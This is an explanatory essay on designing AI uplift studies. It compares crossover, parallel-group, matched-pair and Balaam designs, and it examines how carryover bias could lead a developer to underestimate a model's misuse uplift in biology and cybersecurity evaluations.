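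A third problem, which predates both studies, is that participants may have become slower at working without AI. *cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that engineers who have grown used to AI are now much slower without it than engineers were before they had it, and gives the example of a task that took 8 hours in 2024 and now takes 20. If this is right, months of earlier AI use have slowed the unaided condition for everyone, and neither randomisation nor a washout of a few weeks would reverse that. This would raise the measured speedup, whereas selection lowers it. Whether it counts as a bias depends on the question. The slower figure suits an employer who wants to know what would happen if AI disappeared tomorrow, but not someone comparing today's engineers with those of 2022.

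### Randomising whole developers

METR is also considering a parallel-group trial, in which each developer uses AI on all tasks or on none. It expects this to reduce the selection of tasks but to lead more developers to refuse to take part, since those who dislike losing AI on half of their work would object more to losing it on all of it. The design would also have less statistical power. If a tenth of the variation left after adjusting for forecasts lay between developers, 800 tasks from 57 people would provide only about as much information as 350 independent tasks.

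The loss could be smaller, because in the first study, knowing who did a task added little once the analysis included the forecast. Randomising developers would also stop anyone from carrying knowledge from an AI task to an unaided one, an advantage that METR doesn't list. But developers who know their condition in advance might choose different work. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before they had AI, on the tasks they choose once they have it, and in the value of their work, and shows that these can differ greatly. To keep the groups comparable, developers would have to list their tasks before learning their condition.

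METR also considered shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and giving everyone a fixed task. It has also used surveys, including one reported in May 2026 in which 349 technical workers estimated that AI had changed the value of their work by a median factor of 1.4 to 2. METR warned that the true figure might be lower. There is good reason to take that warning seriously, because developers in the first study felt faster with AI when they were actually slower.

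In its November pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned each participant to one of two AI models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for training an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

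Participants couldn't withhold tasks, and each used only one of the two models in the experiment, so nothing could carry over from one condition to the other. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason developers had for refusing. But the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, which is what most uplift studies are meant to measure.

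## Which design should a study of AI misuse uplift use?

Some uplift studies test whether an AI system would help people do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. They usually need a condition without AI, to measure what AI adds to the search engine a would-be attacker already has. Many are small. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), a later version of their interview study, Paskov, Wei and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with the experts who ran them. The studies had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Seven looked at worst-case misuse.

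A team with 40 or even 110 participants has good reason to want a crossover's precision. But if participants remember what the AI taught them, a crossover makes the AI look less helpful than it is. In a misuse study, that could lead a developer to release a dangerous model without enough safeguards.

### How four recent studies assigned people

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a parallel-group trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five hands-on tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks.

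Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, so what they learned from the AI in the first week could still help them in the eighth. In a parallel-group trial, that benefit counts towards the AI group's result. In a crossover, half the participants would have carried that knowledge into the condition without AI, and anyone who had already completed the tasks could hardly have started them again as a novice.

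The trial's main weakness was that so few people finished the work. The success rate with AI could plausibly have been anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. Testing each person both with and without AI would not have fixed this, because most people would probably have failed twice. Recording partial progress helped more. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, which suggests a modest benefit that the final success rates did not show.

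*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on difficult biology questions and computer-based tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did many tasks over two months, alternating between AI and internet-only access. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, each worked in only one condition and typically did one task.

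AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The abstract describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but accuracy rose from about 5 percent to 17 percent, a little over three times. The limitations section doesn't mention carryover, although a fixed alternation has the same problem as a two-session crossover.

In this case, retained knowledge can't have hidden much of the uplift. On one virology test, novices scored 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it. Even if every correct unaided answer came from something the AI had taught them earlier, that would have raised their unaided score by only about 5 points. Lower effort without AI could have exaggerated the uplift, since most people doing the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers. But experts without AI scored only 22 percent on the same test, so novices probably didn't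 lose many points by giving up early. The finding of a large uplift is therefore fairly safe.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had ChatGPT and the internet, and five had only the internet. Each person could attempt a three-day procedure up to twice but stayed in the same condition, so the study was not a crossover.

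On the first attempt, three people in the ChatGPT group and one in the internet group finished. The text reports that one more internet participant succeeded on the second attempt, which would make two, but it gives the group's total as three. The table of individual results shows that two more internet participants succeeded, which makes that group's total three of five, compared with four of five in the ChatGPT group. If we count only attempts whose product the laboratory confirmed, the totals were three with ChatGPT and two without.

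Two of the four internet participants who failed at first succeeded on their second attempt, after brief guidance from a specialist. If the researchers had given them ChatGPT for that attempt, those successes would have looked like uplift from AI. Counterbalancing can cancel this kind of improvement on average, but not reliably with five people in each order, and not if only those who failed try again.

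Matching can also make a small trial more precise. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which people attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. They matched 40 people into 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI coding agent. Everyone then spent eight hours on a copy of the same network.

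The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, and average scores were 66 with AI and 27 without. The effect was large enough to detect without testing anyone twice. A crossover would also have needed a second network of similar difficulty, since participants would already have explored the first one.

Matching adds more precision when the matching variable predicts scores better. If both members of a pair have the same pretest score, and the pretest has a correlation of ρ with the outcome, their outcomes have a correlation of ρ², which makes the estimate as precise as that of a parallel-group trial adjusted for the pretest. For the forty novices, the standard error would be 5.5 points. If the researchers matched people on something that had a correlation of only 0.3 with the outcome, perhaps years of experience, the standard error would be about 6.0, barely better than the 6.3 of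 an unmatched trial.

### Current guidance on carryover

None of the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers carryover within one person, crossover designs or washout periods, so researchers planning a misuse study will find little advice there on carryover. The closest guideline is to check whether learning or task order affected the results. A separate list of threats includes participants improving because they have taken the same test before, and control participants gaining access to the AI.

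*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets reporting rules only for benchmarks, which test an AI model without human participants, but an appendix offers preliminary advice on uplift studies. It warns that participants who know each other may share information, and that teaching only the AI group how to use AI may also teach them some chemistry or biology. It suggests training both groups, as Hong and colleagues did by giving everyone four hours of AI training before randomisation. The concern about training resembles carryover, since in both cases people learn about the subject while using the AI, but the appendix doesn't discuss participants who switch conditions.

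Paskov and colleagues likewise discuss knowledge that spreads from one participant to another, but not knowledge that one participant carries between sessions. The omission is understandable, because 15 of their 16 studies were randomised trials with at least two arms, and most such trials probably keep each person in one arm. But the alternating group in Zhang and colleagues' study shows that the problem does arise in misuse research.

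Readers may not be able to tell when it does. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that model cards, the reports developers publish about their models, often leave it unclear what an uplift study involved. Developers could remove much of this uncertainty by reporting how many conditions each person worked in and in what order. These details would seldom reveal anything dangerous.

### Which mistake is worse?

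Suppose a developer adds strong safeguards to any model that raises novices' scores by 15 points or more. It releases a model without them only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for this uplift is below 15 points. If a model's true uplift is exactly 15 points, an unbiased study of any size would lead the developer to wrongly release it without the safeguards 2.5 percent of the time.

Now suppose the developer runs a crossover with forty novices, and what they learn in the AI session adds 6 points more to their next score than what they learn in the unaided session. The expected estimate is then 12 points, and the chance of wrongly clearing the model rises to 16 percent. If novices kept the AI's entire boost to their first score, the expected estimate would be 7.5 points, and the developer would wrongly clear the model about two times in three.

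Lower effort or missed practice would bias the estimate upwards instead. With a differential carryover of −6, the expected estimate would be 18, and the developer would almost never clear the model by mistake. Harmless models would also look more dangerous, but the developer would still clear a model with no uplift 97 percent of the time.

Underestimating uplift is more dangerous than overestimating it, because a developer can remove an unnecessary safeguard later but may not be able to take back a model. STREAM notes that releasing a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) is often irreversible. Overestimates also do harm if they keep useful systems from biologists and security teams.

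A team that can't tell whether retained knowledge or lower effort will have the larger effect should plan for the underestimate.

### The trade-off with 40, 110 and 160 people

A crossover can have a smaller typical error than a parallel-group trial and still be a poor basis for clearing a model. The next table compares the designs at three sample sizes, again with a true uplift of 15 and a differential carryover of 6. The middle size is the median that Paskov and colleagues report. The last two columns apply to the crossover.

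| People | Typical error, parallel | Typical error, pretest-adjusted | Typical error, crossover | Interval contains true uplift | Model wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 84% | 16% |
| 110 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 65% | 35% |
| 160 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 52% | 48% |

The crossover has the smallest typical error with 40 people. The pretest-adjusted trial is slightly better than the crossover with 110, and both parallel-group trials are slightly better with 160. The crossover's interval becomes less reliable as the study grows, so a developer that used this design and spent four times as much on participants would be three times as likely to clear the model by mistake.

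The variance formulas can also be used to work out how much differential carryover a crossover can have before its error exceeds that of a parallel-group trial. The crossover's mean squared error (the square of the typical error) is its variance plus D²/4, where D is the differential carryover. With forty people, that is 10 + D²/4, compared with 40 for the unadjusted parallel-group trial and 30 for the pretest-adjusted one. The crossover therefore has a smaller error than the unadjusted trial if D is below about 11 points, and a smaller error than the adjusted trial if D is below about 9. These limits fall to 6.6 and 5.4 with 110 people, and to 5.5 and 4.5 with 160.

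Those limits are too loose for a safety decision. When the crossover's typical error equals that of the pretest-adjusted trial, its 95 percent interval contains the true uplift only 71 percent of the time, whatever the sample size. When its typical error equals that of the unadjusted trial, the interval contains the true uplift 59 percent of the time. For the interval to contain it at least 90 percent of the time, D must be no larger than about 4 points with 40 people, 2.5 with 110 or 2 with 160.

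Researchers could instead widen the crossover's interval to allow for the largest D they consider plausible. With forty people, the crossover's ordinary upper limit is 6.2 points above its estimate, and allowing for a D of 6 points raises that to 9.2. The pretest-adjusted trial's upper limit is 10.7 points above its estimate, so the crossover loses its advantage once researchers have to allow for a D of about 9 points. With 160 people, that threshold falls to about 4.5 points.

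A limit that low would be hard to justify for a long study. Contractor and Reyes measured a gain equivalent to about 6 points on the novices' scale after no more than 35 minutes of study. Yu and colleagues' task took eight hours, and the laboratory trial lasted eight weeks. People may learn far more in that time, but they may also learn more without AI, so we can't determine the size of the difference from either study.

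Clearing harmless models also requires precision, which is a crossover's main advantage. If a model gives no uplift and nothing carries over, a crossover with 40 people would clear it more than 99 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the pretest-adjusted trial and 66 percent for the unadjusted trial of the same size. With 110 people, the median size of these studies, the pretest-adjusted trial would also clear it more than 99 percent of the time, so a crossover's extra precision would hardly improve this decision. The extra precision would matter more if the threshold were 5 points instead of 15.

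### The uplift an attacker would get

A person planning an attack would probably keep using the AI for weeks, and anything they learned from it would add to the danger. Comparing people who have AI throughout with people who never have it is therefore usually more relevant to misuse than comparing their first attempts.

In the earlier example, the uplift from continued access was 15 points in the first session and 21 in the second. The average is 18, while the crossover's expected estimate is 12.

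A parallel-group trial can measure continued access by keeping each person in one condition for several tasks, which also makes each person's average score more reliable. With two tasks each, the standard error for the forty novices would be 5.5 points without a pretest and 4.5 with one. Even with the pretest, the standard error is larger than the crossover's 3.2, and each person needs three sessions if the pretest is as long as a task. But in this design, the knowledge people retain is part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

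Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before. This would work well in such a trial, because someone who got stuck on the first day would still provide useful data on the second and third. They also argue that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies, and that researchers should focus on describing how people use the AI. That is reasonable for a pilot with ten people, but a developer that wants to release a model on the grounds that its uplift is small needs an upper limit on that uplift, which observations alone can't provide.

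### Choosing a design

The table compares four options, with standard errors for forty novices.

| Design | When to choose it | Standard error | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel-group trial with a pretest | Most studies of novices, especially if the AI can teach the task | 5.5 | Needs more people than a crossover for the same precision |
| Matched pairs | One long task that people can't sensibly repeat, and a good predictor of their scores | 5.5 with exact matching on a pretest, about 6 with a weak predictor | If one person leaves, the partner's score is hard to use |
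| Crossover with the first period as primary analysis | A second session is cheap, and a more precise but less certain estimate would be useful | 5.5 with a pretest for the primary estimate, 3.2 for the crossover | The main result is no more precise than a parallel-group trial's |
| Balaam's design, in which some people keep the same condition | What people retain is part of the research question, and well over 100 people are available | 4.1 | Assumes that uplift is the same in both sessions |

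A parallel-group trial with a pretest should be the default. The pretest must come before randomisation and should resemble the main task closely enough to predict performance, without teaching people how to do it. In the laboratory trial, the baseline surveys came at the fifth session, after people had started work. A short aptitude test might have been useful, since people in the internet group who scored higher on nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at one of the core tasks.

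Matching and pretest adjustment use much the same information, so a team with a good pretest gains little by also matching on it. Matching is most useful in very small studies, where chance could put most of the experienced people in one group. But it requires recruiting everyone before assigning anyone, which can be awkward if participants join over several months.

If a team runs a crossover with the first period as its primary analysis, it should use the first-period comparison to decide whether to clear the model. It should keep the second period, with fresh tasks in counterbalanced order, for a sensitivity analysis. If the crossover estimate is lower, the team shouldn't switch to it just because its interval is narrower.

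A developer can ban a suspicious user but can't remove what that person has already learned. Balaam's design can measure how much of the benefit remains by comparing people who lose the AI after one session with people who never had it. In the earlier example, 6 points would remain, but even a study with 160 people would detect a differential carryover of that size only slightly more than half the time.

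### When there are only twelve experts

The case for a crossover is strongest when a study needs specialists, who can be expensive or scarce. Paskov and colleagues describe a study of legal work that recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. A biosecurity team might find only a dozen people with the right training and security clearance, and replacing them with students would change what the study measures.

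With twelve people and the same spread and correlation as before, the standard error would be 5.8 points for a crossover and about 10 for a pretest-adjusted parallel-group trial. The crossover would have the larger typical error only if D exceeded about 16 points, which is more than the true uplift. Giving each expert more tasks in one condition wouldn't be enough, because even with a pretest, the parallel-group trial would need an unlimited number of tasks per person to match the crossover.

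Experts may also suit the design better than novices. They already know the standard methods, so they may learn less from an hour with an AI system, and their scores may be more consistent from one task to the next. A crossover could help with motivation too. According to the trial guidelines, control participants may become discouraged, or try unusually hard to prove they can manage without AI. Everyone in a crossover gets to use the AI, which should reduce both reactions.

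These are good reasons to choose a crossover over a parallel-group trial with twelve people, but a crossover that small is still too imprecise to clear a model. Its 95 percent interval would be about plus or minus 13 points, and allowing for a differential carryover of up to 6 points would add another 3 to the upper limit. Even if the estimate were zero, an uplift of about 16 points would still be plausible.

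Experts may also have a lot to learn from AI. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. An AI system that can help novices outscore experts can probably provide information that the experts lack, and experts may be better than novices at understanding and remembering its explanations.

If no more experts are available, a crossover is still the best way to use the twelve. The team should publish the first-session results separately and state the largest carryover it considers plausible. A large estimated uplift would be a good reason to add safeguards, even though lower effort or missed practice might have inflated it, but a small estimate should not be enough to justify releasing the model without safeguards.
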